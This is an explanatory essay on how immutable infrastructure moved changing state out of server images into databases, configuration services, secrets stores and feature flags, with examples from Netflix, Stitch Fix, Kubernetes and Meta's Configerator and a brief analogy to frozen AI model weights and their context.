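# How immutable infrastructure relocated mutable state, and whether frozen AI models will do the same

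## What is immutable infrastructure, and what was it meant to fix?

Immutable infrastructure is a way of running computer systems in which nobody modifies a server after it starts. A server is a computer, today often a virtual one rented from a cloud provider, that runs software for other computers to use. To change a server, for example to update an application, apply a security patch or adjust an operating system setting, engineers build a new image, start new servers from it and delete the old ones. An image is a saved, versioned copy of a server's operating system, software and built-in settings, and any number of identical servers can start from it. The name dates from 2013. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* said that no rigorous definition existed yet and that the full practice needs a cloud, where a program can create or delete a server on request.

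Immutable infrastructure was meant to control state, which is any stored information that affects what a system does next. State is mutable if it can change while the system is in use. On a traditional server, nearly everything on the disk is mutable state, including the programs, and many people change it over the years.

### The server nobody dares to touch

In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, Chad Fowler (2013), then chief technology officer of the company behind the to-do list application Wunderlist, described what happens to such a machine. The trouble usually starts with an outage. Somebody edits a settings file by hand to restore the service, meaning to add the edit to the official configuration later. Scheduled jobs turn up that do something important and that only one person knows about. After a few years, people can install new software on the server only by following a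 particular manual procedure. Its operating system has either been patched many times or never been patched, and if never, people are now afraid to start. People are also afraid to replace the machine, because nobody has a full list of what it does.

Engineers call a one-of-a-kind machine like this a snowflake server. *No snowflakes allowed* (2013), a system administrator's blog post, uses the word more narrowly, for a server that never came under automated management, perhaps because automating a single odd machine didn't seem worth the effort. Snowflakes often run fine. Rachel Laycock of the software consultancy Thoughtworks said in a talk reported by htxt that teams end up with "a server that's working perfectly, but you don't know why".

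Configuration drift is the process that produces snowflakes. In February 2012, *Configuration Drift* (Morris, 2012) defined it as running servers becoming more and more different from one another over time, through manual changes, updates and "general entropy". That July, *Phoenix Server* (Fowler, 2012) defined it as unrecorded ad hoc changes to a system's configuration. The two usually occur together, but either can happen without the other. If an engineer changes one server out of twelve and logs the change properly, the servers now differ but haven't drifted in Fowler's sense. If someone makes the same unrecorded edit on all twelve, they have all drifted in his sense, even though they still match. Fowler's definition is closer to the practical problem, which is that a team can't reliably reproduce changes it has no record of.

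### Correcting servers while they run

The first widely used remedy left servers running and repeatedly corrected their configuration. Mark Burgess began CFEngine in Oslo in 1993, and Puppet (2005) and Chef (2009) later followed its approach. Earlier automation mostly consisted of scripts, which list commands to carry out. Burgess (1998) explained in *Computer Immunology* that a CFEngine administrator instead describes what the system should look like, and the tool does nothing more once the system matches that description. A small program on each server, called the agent, runs at intervals, compares the machine with the central description and corrects any differences.

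Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, put the idea into two equations. Let $q$ be whatever state the server happens to be in, $q_0$ the state that the policy calls for, and $\hat{O}$ the repair operation. Then

$$\hat{O}q = q_0, \qquad \hat{O}q_0 = q_0.$$

The repair leads to the desired state from any starting point, though in practice a complicated repair may need several runs. Once the machine is in that state, applying the repair again changes nothing. Burgess called this convergence. It is stronger than the more familiar property of idempotence, $\hat{O}^2 = \hat{O}$, which only requires that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. By 2005 CFEngine was running on close to a million machines.

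But $q$ covers only part of a server's disk. Call the part that the policy mentions $m$ and everything else $u$. Roughly, a run of the agent turns $(m, u)$ into $(m_0, u)$, repairing the first part and leaving the second unchanged. Two servers that differ in $u$ will therefore still differ no matter how many times the agent runs. And $u$ is big. In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) pointed out that a disk of $N$ bits has $2^N$ possible states, while a typical shop using these tools managed a few hundred files or fewer. They argued that nobody can declare the leftover differences harmless, because nobody knows today which files some future change will depend on.

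Morris explained in *Configuration Synchronization* (2013) why teams didn't write fuller policies. Somebody has to write, test and maintain a rule for each element, and the work grows faster than the number of rules because the elements interact. Software packages install other packages automatically, so much of what is on a server was never named by anyone and may change without notice. Things that should be absent are the hardest to cover, because the tools of the time removed an unwanted file only if the policy listed it, and the list of possible unwanted files is endless. Teams therefore specified only the part of the system that mattered most to them, 5 to 20 percent by Morris's rule of thumb, and left the rest at its defaults. Morris added that this generally works. When it fails, though, the cause lies in a part of the machine that nobody was watching.

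Drift also discourages people from using the tools meant to fix it. Infrastructure as Code, a website about managing servers through automation, describes an "automation fear spiral". A team runs its configuration tool only when it needs a specific change, so some servers go a long time without a run. The next run then applies so many changes at once that something is almost certain to break. Running the tool every hour breaks the spiral, but only for the part of the disk that the tool manages.

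### From correcting to replacing

Traugott and Brown already had a different answer in 2002. Keep an ordered journal of every change made to a machine since its first installation, and to get another one like it, replay the journal on a blank disk. Order matters because an earlier change can alter the effect of a later one. They called the result congruence, and they defined it by the contents of the disk and not by the machine's behaviour, on the grounds that the first can be fully described and the second cannot. They also left user data and log files out of the description. An image has both of these features: it fixes what is on the disk at the start, and it leaves out the data that users produce afterwards. (The two were promoting their own tool, isconf, so their claim that this was also the cheapest way to run servers needs some discounting.)

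In a 2012 article, Martin Fowler proposed regularly destroying servers and rebuilding them from a known starting point. He called these phoenix servers, a name suggested by his colleague Kornelis Sietsma. Rebuilding removes $u$ without anyone having to list what is in it, because whatever people added by hand disappears with the old machine. Fowler recommended combining this with repeated correction, which is usually faster and less disruptive.

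The next step was to forbid changes between rebuilds. On 13 June 2013, Morris argued in *Immutable Server* (2013) that running a configuration tool on short-lived servers brings little benefit and risks introducing an untested change each time. An immutable server is one that nobody modifies after it starts; a server built from a newer image replaces it. Morris credited the term to Ben Butler-Cole, another colleague, and noted that Netflix already worked this way, though as far as he knew it didn't use the name. The terms were not yet settled, and Thoughtworks' *Immutable servers* (2012), in text dated May 2013, treated "immutable servers" and "phoenix servers" as two names for one thing. Ten days after Morris's article, Chad Fowler's post extended the principle from single servers to the whole system under the title "immutable infrastructure", and O'Reilly credits him with coining the phrase.

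In 2002, Traugott and Brown described "cloning" as an older practice in which administrators copied a disk from one machine to another and then went on changing the copies. Immutable infrastructure added the rule that the copies must not be changed.

### One update, three ways

Suppose a company runs twelve web servers and has to install a corrected version of an encryption library. Somebody once added a plugin by hand to one of the servers that works only with the old version.

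With repeated correction, an engineer changes the version number in the central definition and tries it on a test machine. Over the next hour, the agent on each server fetches the definition, finds the old library and installs the new one. Eleven servers are fine, but the plugin on the twelfth stops working. The test could not have caught this because the test machine never had the plugin. The agent will still log a success.

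With phoenix servers, the engineer makes the same edit, and the team then destroys the servers a few at a time and rebuilds each one from a base image, running the configuration tool on the new machine. All twelve come up with the new library and without the plugin. The plugin would already have disappeared at the first rebuild after somebody installed it, probably soon enough for that person to remember installing it. Servers can still end up different, because people can log in and change them between rebuilds, and because each rebuild downloads its software again. Traugott and Brown repeatedly saw a list of packages produce a working machine and then, a few weeks later, fail to do so, because the public servers that supplied the packages had switched to newer versions.

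With immutable servers, the team builds a server once and then copies it. *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* (2016) describes how the clothing company Stitch Fix does this. Its engineers bundle the application's code, a list of the other software it needs and its startup scripts into a package. They install the package on a clean copy of Amazon's version of Linux and save the result as an image. Amazon's cloud then starts a group of servers from that image behind a load balancer, which divides incoming requests among them. The company in the library example would test the image, start twelve servers from it, send traffic to them and delete the old twelve. If the new servers had problems, it would start servers from the previous image.

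This scheme still uses the correction tools, but runs them earlier. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the image-building tool Packer, said in InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure* that Packer starts a temporary server, runs Chef on it and saves the result as an image. He compared this to compiling a program, because the uncertain work happens once, before release, and every copy is the same. Making the next image still requires a working build, however. On the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering, Chad Fowler recalled that Wunderlist's servers ran for long periods without maintenance, and that when his team finally had to change something, parts of the build no longer worked because outside software had changed.

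Replacement also makes small changes take more work. Morris noted in 2012 that adjusting one web server setting, a minute's work by hand, now meant building and releasing a whole machine. Chad Fowler told InfoQ that, as a compromise, he let people fix a live server by hand in emergencies, provided the team then marked it for replacement.

### The model from functional programming

Chad Fowler took the word "immutable" from functional programming, a style of programming in which data never changes once created. In most programming languages, adding a 4 to a list of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 changes the list for all the code that uses it, even if the author of that code didn't expect it. In a functional language such as Haskell or Clojure, adding a 4 creates a second list and leaves the first unchanged. A programmer can then tell what the first list contains by looking only at the line that created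 it, without tracing everything that might have changed it since.

The same reasoning applies to a server. If automation created it and nobody has changed it, you can tell from its image what software and settings it started with. In the InfoQ discussion, Chad Fowler extended the parallel to garbage collection, the process by which functional languages discard data that nothing refers to any more. His scheme likewise discards a server that someone has altered.

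Fowler said that programmers' faith in immutable data rested on "informal empirical evidence", and for servers he could offer about four months of his own company's experience. This is a practitioner's testimony, but the mechanism needs little more evidence because a manual edit cannot outlive the server it was made on. We can infer much less from this about the whole system, since a useful functional program still has to read input and store results somewhere, and so does a server. Burgess told InfoQ that "immutable" was "a misnomer", partly for this reason, and in Morris's article, settings were expected to come from outside the server and valuable data to outlive it.

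AI language models have a similar split between a fixed part and a changing one. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. Its context is the text it receives when it runs, including instructions, retrieved documents and notes from earlier work. Nobody updates a frozen model's weights after release, so it can be copied and run many times with the same weights, much as many servers can be started from the same image. The context can differ on every run, and a person or program has to store the text that goes into it. If the weights stop changing, does the whole system stop changing, or does the change move into that text?

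## Where did the changing state go when servers stopped changing?

For servers, most of the changing state went into databases, attached disks, settings stores and secrets stores, as the people who proposed immutable servers intended. Morris wrote in *Immutable Server* that a phoenix server's complete state consists of its base image, automated configuration management and data. According to a footnote, the data includes database files, anything else the application manages, runtime state, log files and any configuration that comes from outside. An immutable server does without the automated configuration management, which leaves the base image and the data.

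Morris also suggested where to put each piece. Settings could come from values that the cloud platform attaches to a new machine, or from a central registry such as Zookeeper, a program that keeps small shared records for many servers. Logs could go to a central log server. Files could go on a shared file system, or on a disk that engineers move from the old server to its replacement. For databases, Morris noted that "you can pass the buck" to a service that someone else maintains, such as Amazon's RDS. Morris recommended keeping per-server settings few and testing changes to them automatically where feasible, evidently expecting that they could cause trouble too.

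Chad Fowler proposed immutability for infrastructure only "where possible", and he told InfoQ that his team at Wunderlist had "cheats". His example was relational databases. He thought they could be handled immutably, but that hadn't been worth the effort for a company that made applications, so he was handing more and more to services like Amazon's RDS. His goal was an infrastructure made up entirely of replaceable components and "pieces we don't manage directly". A database on RDS is one of those pieces, and it changes just as much as it would if Wunderlist ran it.

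Stitch Fix defines the pattern as covering everything in an application "that is not data". The company enforces this separation with a Netflix program called Chaos Monkey, which deletes servers at random every hour, affecting each application at most once a day. The deletions are mainly practice for real failures, but they also reveal when a developer has left data on a server, and the developer then has to move it somewhere else.

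### The twelve-factor rules

Application developers had made the same distinction two years earlier. Wiggins (2011), in *III. Config*, required a strict separation between configuration and code, and tested it by asking whether you could publish the code without giving away any passwords. The rule is part of the Twelve-Factor App, a set of twelve rules for building web applications. *Twelve-Factor App Methodology is now Open Source* (Katz, 2024) announced that it had become an open-source project in November 2024.

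The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config* defines configuration as everything likely to vary between deploys. A deploy is one running copy of the application, such as the test copy or the one customers use. Database addresses and passwords therefore count as configuration. Settings that are the same in every copy, such as which piece of code handles which web address, stay in the code. The application reads its configuration from environment variables, which are named values a program receives when it starts.

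The Twelve-Factor App's *VI. Processes* says a running program must keep nothing of lasting value in its memory or on its local disk, because the next request may reach a different server and a restart usually wipes both. The rule forbids "sticky sessions", in which a website stores a visitor's session in one server's memory and keeps sending the visitor back to that server. Session data belongs in a shared store that deletes it after a set time. O'Reilly's *Stateless processes in cloud-native apps* explains that state can exist, but only outside the application, and that a stateless database would make no sense.

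The shared stores are "backing services", a term that covers any service the application uses over the network. The Twelve-Factor App's *IV. Backing services* treats each one as an attachment whose address is in the configuration. If the production database malfunctions, an administrator can restore a recent backup onto a new database server and attach that one instead, without changing the code. The same code can therefore start reading different data, with no record of the switch in the code.

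### From start-up to the first answer

Suppose the company in the library example runs an online shop. Between starting and answering its first customer, one of its twelve web servers reads roughly the following from outside its image.

1. The machine asks the local network for an IP address, the number that other computers use to reach it. The image can't contain this, since twelve servers need twelve different addresses. Burgess gave the same example in the InfoQ discussion.
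2. It reads the values that the cloud platform attached to it at creation, for example that it belongs to the live shop and not to a test copy.
3. If it needs files that outlive it, it connects to an attached disk, which may hold everything that earlier servers wrote there.
4. The application starts and reads its settings, such as the database's address and the order value above which delivery is free. It also reads its feature flags, which are settings that switch pieces of installed code on or off.
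5. It fetches a database password and the private key for the shop's web address from a secrets store, a service that holds passwords, keys and certificates and hands them to servers when they run.
6. It looks up the payment service in a service registry, a list of where other services are running at the moment.
7. The load balancer requests a test page. At Stitch Fix, new servers get traffic only once this health check succeeds. Customers in turn find the load balancer through a DNS entry, a record outside the server that translates a name into an address.
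8. A customer asks to see their basket. The server reads the customer's session from a shared store and the prices from the database, and then sends the page.

The engineers fixed the image before step 1. People and programs can change everything else on the list without building a new one. As an equation:

$$\text{behaviour} = f(\text{image},\ \text{settings},\ \text{flags},\ \text{secrets},\ \text{data},\ \text{request})$$

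Settings here include network addresses and the service registry, and data includes session data and files on attached disks. The request includes its arrival time, which will matter for certificates. Immutability fixes the first input and lets the other five change. The middle four are the server's external state, meaning everything stored outside the image that changes what the system does.

The equation also limits what testing an image can establish. Testing rules out one large class of surprises, differences in the installed software. But configuration, by the twelve-factor definition, is what differs between testing and production, and the data usually differs too. Stitch Fix's claim that a service that works in testing will work "exactly the same" in production because the image is identical is therefore too strong.

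### One image, two answers

Two servers can also disagree within production. Suppose the shop charges \$5 for delivery unless the order reaches a threshold, and the threshold is a setting. Server A started on Monday, when it was \$50. On Tuesday somebody lowers it to \$40. On Wednesday traffic rises and the cloud platform starts server B from the same image. Both images have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so we can be confident that the two are identical. A customer now submits a \$45 order. With all the other inputs equal,

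$$f(\text{image},\ 50,\ \ldots,\ \text{order of } \$45) = \$50, \qquad f(\text{image},\ 40,\ \ldots,\ \text{order of } \$45) = \$45.$$

The customer pays for delivery if the load balancer happens to send the request to server A. Nobody has logged in to either machine or broken any rule of immutable infrastructure.

This can easily happen in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. A container is a packaged program that starts from an image, much as a server does but faster, and Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods. It keeps ordinary settings outside the image, in objects called ConfigMaps. According to Kubernetes' *ConfigMaps* documentation, a pod that receives a setting as an environment variable keeps the old value until it restarts, which is what happened to server A. A pod that receives the setting as a file usually gets the new value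 while it runs, after a delay. Even then, an application that loads its configuration only at start-up keeps using the old value, according to Kubernetes' *Updating Configuration via a ConfigMap*. So to predict what a server will charge, you need to know the setting's current value, its history and how the program reads it.

One remedy is to freeze the settings as well. In The Twelve-Factor App's *V. Build, release, run*, a release combines a build of the code with the current configuration and gets its own ID. Nobody may alter a release after creating it, so changing the delivery threshold creates a new one. Servers A and B would then have different release IDs, and an engineer comparing them would see the problem at once. Similarly, since Kubernetes 1.19, an engineer can mark a ConfigMap as immutable, after which changing it means deleting it and creating another. According to the Kubernetes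 documentation, one reason to do this is to protect against accidental updates that could cause outages.

A release contains the database's address but not its data. Two servers with the same release ID will still return different results on different days, as they should, because new customer orders change the data.

### Why an old image does not bring back old data

A database runs on a server, and that server can also start from an image. But destroying the server might destroy its state too, as Hashimoto told InfoQ. Attached disks solve this by separating the data's lifetime from the server's. In Kubernetes these disks are called persistent volumes, which the *Persistent Volumes* documentation describes as having a lifecycle independent of any pod that uses them. An engineer can delete a database pod, start another from a newer image and connect it to the same disk without losing any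 rows.

Another setting determines how long the disk itself survives. A pod gets its disk through a claim, which is a request for storage of a given size and kind. When somebody deletes the claim, a policy called Retain keeps the disk and its contents, while Delete removes both. Disks that the system creates on demand have the Delete policy unless an administrator chooses otherwise, so the default may not suit a team with valuable data.

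Keeping the data safe complicates rollback, one of the main attractions of immutable servers. In the library example, the company could return to the previous image because the library didn't affect stored data, but many updates do. A new version of an application often needs a different schema (the database's structure of tables and columns), which engineers change with a script called a migration. Because all the servers share one database, a migration changes it for both old and new images.

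Spring's *Zero Downtime Deployment with a Database* (2016), from the makers of a framework for Java applications, demonstrates the danger with a table of people in which a developer wants to rename the column `last_name` to `surname`. Suppose the shop does the same. Image 41 reads `last_name`, and image 42 reads `surname` and runs the migration when its first server starts:

| Time | What the engineers do | Column in the database | Result |
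|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Run twelve servers from image 41 | `last_name` | The shop works |
| 10:05 | Start servers from image 42, which rename the column | `surname` | The new servers work; any old ones still taking traffic fail |
| 10:10 | Finish replacing the old servers | `surname` | The shop works |
| 10:45 | Find a sales tax bug in image 42 and return to image 41 | `surname` | Every page that needs a customer's last name fails |

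At 10:45 the engineers have restored image 41 exactly. Its code queries a database column that no longer exists, so the rollback meant to fix a tax bug has caused an outage.

They could restore the database from a 10:00 backup, which would bring back the old column but delete every order made since then. JDriven's *Flyway the Right Way* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the migration tool Flyway, calls restoring a backup "quite cumbersome and time-consuming" and recommends writing an undo script for every migration. Here, the script would rename the column back, and image 41 would work again.

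Undo scripts have their own limits. Redgate, the company behind Flyway, notes that an undo script assumes the whole migration succeeded. If a migration of ten statements fails at the fifth, a script that reverses all ten may not help. Some changes can't be reversed without losing data. *Rollbacks and recovery*, from the documentation for the database tool Prisma, describes a rollback that removes a newly added column for display names and triggers a warning about possible data loss. Any display names that users had entered would be deleted with the column. Redgate's *Automating Flyway Undos* notes that undoing a migration, like applying one, requires deciding where the data goes.

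JDriven therefore advises renaming things instead of deleting them. This preserves the data, so the migration can be reversed, but it can still break every server image except the newest, because older images look for the old name.

Spring's alternative, which Redgate also suggests, is to keep the database compatible with older code. For the shop, this would take several releases. Image 42 adds a `surname` column beside `last_name` and copies the names across. It writes to both columns but still reads the old one. Image 43 reads the new column but keeps writing to both. Image 44 stops using `last_name`, and a later release deletes it. At each step the engineers can go back one image, though not necessarily two. If they went from image 44 to 42, customers who had joined under 44 would have no last name, because 42 reads the old column.

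Amazon uses a two-phase version of this for data formats. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a change from XML to JSON, two ways of writing structured data as text. In the first phase, Prepare, every server gets code that can read both formats but still writes XML. In the second, Activate, the servers start writing JSON. If Activate goes wrong, the servers return to the Prepare version, which can read both formats. They can't safely go back any further, because the version before Prepare can't read JSON.

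Amazon also tests rollbacks directly. According to a paper on DynamoDB, Amazon's large database service, quoted by Willison (2022), the "rolled-back state might be different from the initial state of the software". Before every deployment, the DynamoDB team upgrades the software, deliberately rolls it back and then runs functional tests. This suggests that restoring the old software does not always restore the old system. In the InfoQ discussion, Hashimoto claimed only that rolling back to recent versions takes little effort if a team makes small, gradual changes. The shop's experience suggests that the data must also work with the older version.

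Drift is a concern for databases too. Flyway applies numbered migrations in order and keeps a table of which ones ran, when, and who ran them, much like the journal that Traugott and Brown wanted for disks. But Redgate points out that deleting and recreating a database loses this history, and that developers can then edit the old migration files without Flyway detecting it. The new record may therefore differ from what originally happened.

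### How secrets stop an unchanged server

After a rollback, the old image needs data in the old structure but current secrets, such as passwords. If engineers had built a password into image 41 and later changed it, returning to image 41 would bring back a password that no longer works. Storing secrets outside the image avoids this. It also keeps them away from anyone who can copy the image, which is the reason Kubernetes' *Secrets* documentation emphasises.

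The drawback is that the server now depends on a store it doesn't control. In Kubernetes, a pod's containers don't start until every required secret is available. If someone deletes a secret by mistake, pods that have already read it keep running, and the problem may not appear until one of them restarts days later.

A secret can also stop working while the server's copy stays the same, because passwords and keys work only if another system accepts them. If the database's owner revokes a password after a leak, every server that uses it immediately loses access. Teams also replace passwords regularly as a precaution, which is called rotation. *It's been a while since the Twelve-Factor App was created*, an article on how the twelve-factor rules have aged, explains that rotating without downtime requires a period in which the old and new secrets are both valid. The team creates a second password,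 puts it in the store, restarts the servers and only then revokes the first, because any server that hasn't restarted would be locked out.

The twelve-factor rules originally put secrets in environment variables along with other settings. *Twelve factor app methodology*, a developer's notes on the rules, argues against this because error-reporting tools routinely copy all environment variables, every program the application starts inherits them, and there is no record of who read them. It recommends storing only a reference there, which the application uses to fetch the secret at start-up. This is more secure, but it takes the secret out of the release. A team can then change the secret without changing the reference or the release ID.

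Expiry is the oddest case because a system's behaviour can change without anyone doing anything. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to its web address, and certificates have an end date. Suppose the shop starts its servers on 1 March with a certificate valid until 30 May, and then changes nothing. On 31 May, browsers show customers a security warning instead of the shop. The image, settings, flags, secrets and data are the same as on 1 March, and only the date of the request differs.

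Many teams renew certificates automatically and put the new ones in the secrets store. That may not be enough, because a web server that read its certificate at start-up will keep presenting the old one until it reloads or restarts. Replacing servers often helps because each new server picks up the current certificate, so the servers most at risk are reliable ones that nobody has had a reason to replace.

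Kubernetes has been moving towards credentials that expire quickly. Its documentation recommends short-lived, automatically rotating tokens (strings that a program presents to prove who it is) over the older permanent ones, since a stolen token is then useful only briefly. As a result, an "unchanged" server now needs a steady supply of new secrets to keep working.

### Where the stores keep their own state

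Kubernetes stores ConfigMaps and Secrets in etcd, a database that holds all the records of a cluster, the group of machines Kubernetes manages. Ubuntu's *Backing up Kubernetes* explains that the name combines `/etc`, the directory where a Linux machine keeps its settings, with "d" for "distributed". The name fits, because the settings files that administrators used to edit by hand on each server became entries in one shared store.

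The etcd store is an attractive target because Kubernetes doesn't encrypt the secrets in it by default, and anyone with access to it can read or change them. It also needs the sort of care that servers used to need. According to the Kubernetes documentation, administrators should have a backup plan for it. On Amazon's cloud, clusters built with kOps keep etcd's records on two attached disks per controlling machine, according to kOps' *Backing up etcd*. A backup of etcd doesn't include the application's databases or the files on its persistent volumes, which need separate backups.

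In 2014 Chef's *Immutable Infrastructure* argued that full immutability is "a mirage", using etcd as evidence because the store would be useless if nobody ever needed to change its contents. Chef had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it sold a tool for correcting running servers, but it is right about etcd and about customer data, its other example. Its argument about the whole system doesn't show that freezing the servers achieved nothing, because the promise was only that the servers wouldn't change.

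### A machine that forgets everything at every boot

To find out how much of a machine's state has to survive, Christensen (2020) deleted everything else, as described in *Erase your darlings*. Christensen works on NixOS, a version of Linux that builds the whole operating system from a written description, and wanted the benefits of immutable infrastructure on machines that are hard to replace, such as a laptop or a home server.

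NixOS can start with only two directories, `/boot` and `/nix`. The `/nix` directory holds the system's software and configuration in read-only form. Christensen therefore took a snapshot of the empty main file system and set the machine to return to it at every boot. NixOS then recreates the other standard directories from its configuration. A manual fix in `/etc` lasts only until the next restart. Each boot thus erases $u$, the term used in the earlier discussion of CFEngine for the part of the disk that no policy mentions.

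Anything worth keeping now needs an explicit decision. Christensen put users' home directories on separate storage, along with a directory called `/persist`, and gave examples of what goes into it:

- the private keys for WireGuard, a program for encrypted network connections
- saved network connections
- Bluetooth pairings
- the keys by which the machine identifies itself to people who log in remotely
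- the certificates that it obtains automatically for its websites

Many of the items on the list concern the machine's relations with other devices. NixOS can rebuild a web server from a description, but it can't rebuild a key that other computers already trust. A new key would work only after all of them had accepted it. The list depends on the machine's job, and Christensen used the same method on database servers, which have far more to keep.

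Christensen found the process "a bit scary" for the first few weeks, and describes a command that shows what the next restart will delete by comparing the current disk with the empty snapshot. The fear is reasonable, because the debris on an old system "can be load-bearing", according to a later essay that was inspired by Christensen's and quoted by OSNews. Under Christensen's scheme, you find out whether anything depended on that debris when the next restart deletes it. People still work this way, and *Your Server Should Forget Everything, On Purpose* (2026) recommends a set of newer NixOS tools for it.

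The list in `/persist` is about as close as a working machine comes to a complete inventory of its external state, at least the part on its own disk. But it records only locations, not contents. Christensen's configuration lists the Bluetooth directory as one to keep, and that entry stays the same however many devices the machine pairs with.

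## How do configuration services and feature flags change a server that is never modified?

Configuration services and feature flags change what a server does by changing values that its program looks up while it runs. A configuration service is a central store of settings that running servers read and engineers can change without building a new image. The program must already contain the code for each behaviour that a setting can select. The online shop's image might hold both an old checkout page and a new one, plus code that reads a flag to choose between them. Switching the flag on gives every customer the new page without changing the image's hash.

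Facebook built an unusually large configuration service called Configerator. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reported that thousands of engineers were using it to update the site's configuration thousands of times a day. Configerator isn't specific to immutable servers, but the mechanism works equally well on them because changing a setting doesn't change the installed software.

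### From an edit to a running program

To make a program fetch more data in advance, an engineer edits a source file, which is often a short program that generates the settings. Facebook used Python for this, as Pérez (2016) explained in the conference talk *Python as a configuration language*. A compiler turns the file into final values and runs checks that developers have written, such as one that rejects negative numbers. Another engineer reviews the change as they would review code, and changes that affect the website's front end also go through automated tests. Configerator then tries the new values on some live servers for about ten minutes.

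If the trial goes well, the change goes into a repository managed by git, a tool that stores every version of a set of files. This takes about 5 seconds, because git is slow when a repository is large. A program that watches the repository takes about another 5 seconds to fetch the change and write it to Zeus, Facebook's modified version of Zookeeper, the shared-record program that Morris suggested for immutable servers. Zeus sends the change down a tree with three levels. A leader passes it to observers, of which there may be hundreds, each with a complete copy of the settings. The observers notify a small program called a proxy on every server, and the proxy fetches the new value, saves it on the server's disk and supplies it to the application. This last stage takes about 4.5 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents. After the ten-minute trial, then, the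 whole journey takes

$$5 + 5 + 4.5 = 14.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

Git keeps every version, so these changes are not configuration drift in Martin Fowler's sense. An engineer can look up what a setting was last Tuesday. But the record is separate from the image, so comparing two servers' images would not show these changes.

The copy on the server's disk lets the application read the last values that arrived, which may be out of date, even if git, Zeus and the proxy all fail. An older flag system at Uber lacked this protection. Uber had built it as an optional extra, but flags became so common that the company's apps and services came to depend on the system, and on several occasions they all went down because it didn't respond. Facebook's arrangement is safer, but it means that part of every server's disk keeps changing.

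The servers also don't all switch at once. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a blog review with the same title as the paper, reports a gap of 5 to 10 seconds and says Facebook makes developers responsible for ensuring that old and new settings can work side by side. During that gap, two servers could apply different settings, as the shop's did with the \$50 and \$40 delivery thresholds.

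Facebook later replaced the tree because the company had grown to millions of servers. Sending a 5-megabyte settings file to 2,000 servers takes one machine with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection eight seconds, and frequently updated files of that size could take tens of seconds to arrive. In the replacement, Location-Aware Distribution, servers pass updates to one another. One distributing machine can support about 40,000 subscribers instead of 2,500, and the designers aimed to deliver changes in under 5 seconds.

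### What Facebook controlled this way

Besides turning features on, Facebook used these settings to direct traffic. Automated tools changed them to shift users from one region's servers to another's. In an emergency, one change could take all traffic away from a cluster, and another could switch off features that used a lot of computing power. Engineers also ran experiments by giving different users different values and comparing the results.

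Settings also determine which measurements the monitoring system collects, what counts as an anomaly, which engineer gets the alert and what automatic repairs follow. One of those repairs is to reinstall a server from its image, so a setting can affect when a server gets rebuilt.

Tang and colleagues also mention updates to machine learning models, which ranged from kilobytes to gigabytes, according to the 2016 review. Facebook used BitTorrent, a file-sharing method, to send the largest files from server to server. A model that ranked posts, for example, could therefore change completely while the software that ran it stayed the same.

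### Releasing code by changing data

Facebook controlled new features through Gatekeeper, a tool that runs on top of Configerator. Engineers commonly put a feature's code on the live servers, switched off, while they were still developing it. They then turned it on for more and more people by changing its settings, which needed no new source code. A typical launch began with the engineers building the feature, went on to 1%, 10% and 100% of Facebook's employees, then perhaps to 5% of the users in one region, and finally to 1%, 10% and 100% of users worldwide. This is a staged rollout, in which a team releases a change to a small share of servers or users first and widens it only if measurements stay healthy. If they don't, an engineer can switch the feature off immediately, again without new source code.

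To decide whether a particular user gets a feature, Gatekeeper first checks conditions such as the user's country, device or number of friends. If the user meets them, Gatekeeper applies the percentage. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, suggests one simple way to apply a percentage, which is to divide the user's ID number and look at the remainder. If $p$ is the percentage,

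$$\text{feature on} \iff \text{conditions met and } (\text{ID} \bmod 100) < p.$$

Suppose the shop releases its new checkout page this way. Customer 7305 has a remainder of 5, so they see the old page at 1% and the new one from 10% onward. Customer 7342 has a remainder of 42, so they don't see the new page until 100%. Two customers can get different pages from the same server at the same moment, with the same image and settings.

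The conditions are ordinary code, and by 2015 Facebook had written hundreds of them. Engineers used settings to combine them into tens of thousands of projects, so the settings worked rather like a program that people could rewrite while the servers ran. The servers made billions of these checks a second. Tang and colleagues admit that the checks used a significant share of the front-end servers' processing power, but they considered this worthwhile because engineers could try out new features quickly.

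### Meta's use since 2015

*Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a more recent article by a Meta engineer for the @Scale engineering conference series, reports that more than 99% of the thousands of services at Meta, Facebook's parent company, read settings from Configerator while they run. The behaviour of almost every service there therefore depends on more than the installed software. Changes reach over a million servers in seconds, and at peak times people and automated tools make several sets of changes every second, though this peak rate isn't directly comparable with the daily figure from 2015. Gatekeeper was also still in use, according to @Scale (2023). The article is undated, but it uses the name Meta, so it can't be older than October 2021, and it probably dates from 2023 at the latest.

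Phone apps are an even clearer example, because Meta can't replace an app on someone's phone whenever it wants. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou et al., 2024) reports that 1% of the installed copies of Meta's largest Android app were versions more than 987 days old, and the oldest was almost seven years old. The code in those copies was nearly immutable in practice, because their owners hadn't updated it. Meta can still change what the copies do, because the app fetches its settings from Meta's servers. On an average workday, developers change more than 2,700 of the app's configuration values, and across Meta's apps they commit changes to settings about 15 times as often as changes to code.

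Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a developer, Alice, who adds an experimental button to an app. The code reaches users' phones switched off. Alice turns it on for 0.01% of them, tries different colours and sizes on different groups, and turns it off on old versions of Android where it makes the app crash. Most users never see the button, though its code is on their phones. After months of these tests, Alice concludes that the button harms the business, so she removes the code.

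### A million behaviours from one image

One on/off flag gives an image two possible behaviours, and each further flag doubles the number. With $n$ independent flags there are $2^n$ combinations, so for 20 flags

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

At one minute per combination, testing them all would take about two years. The flags must be independent for every combination to produce a distinct behaviour. If one flag hides a button and another sets its colour, the colour flag makes no difference while the button is hidden, so there are fewer distinct behaviours than combinations.

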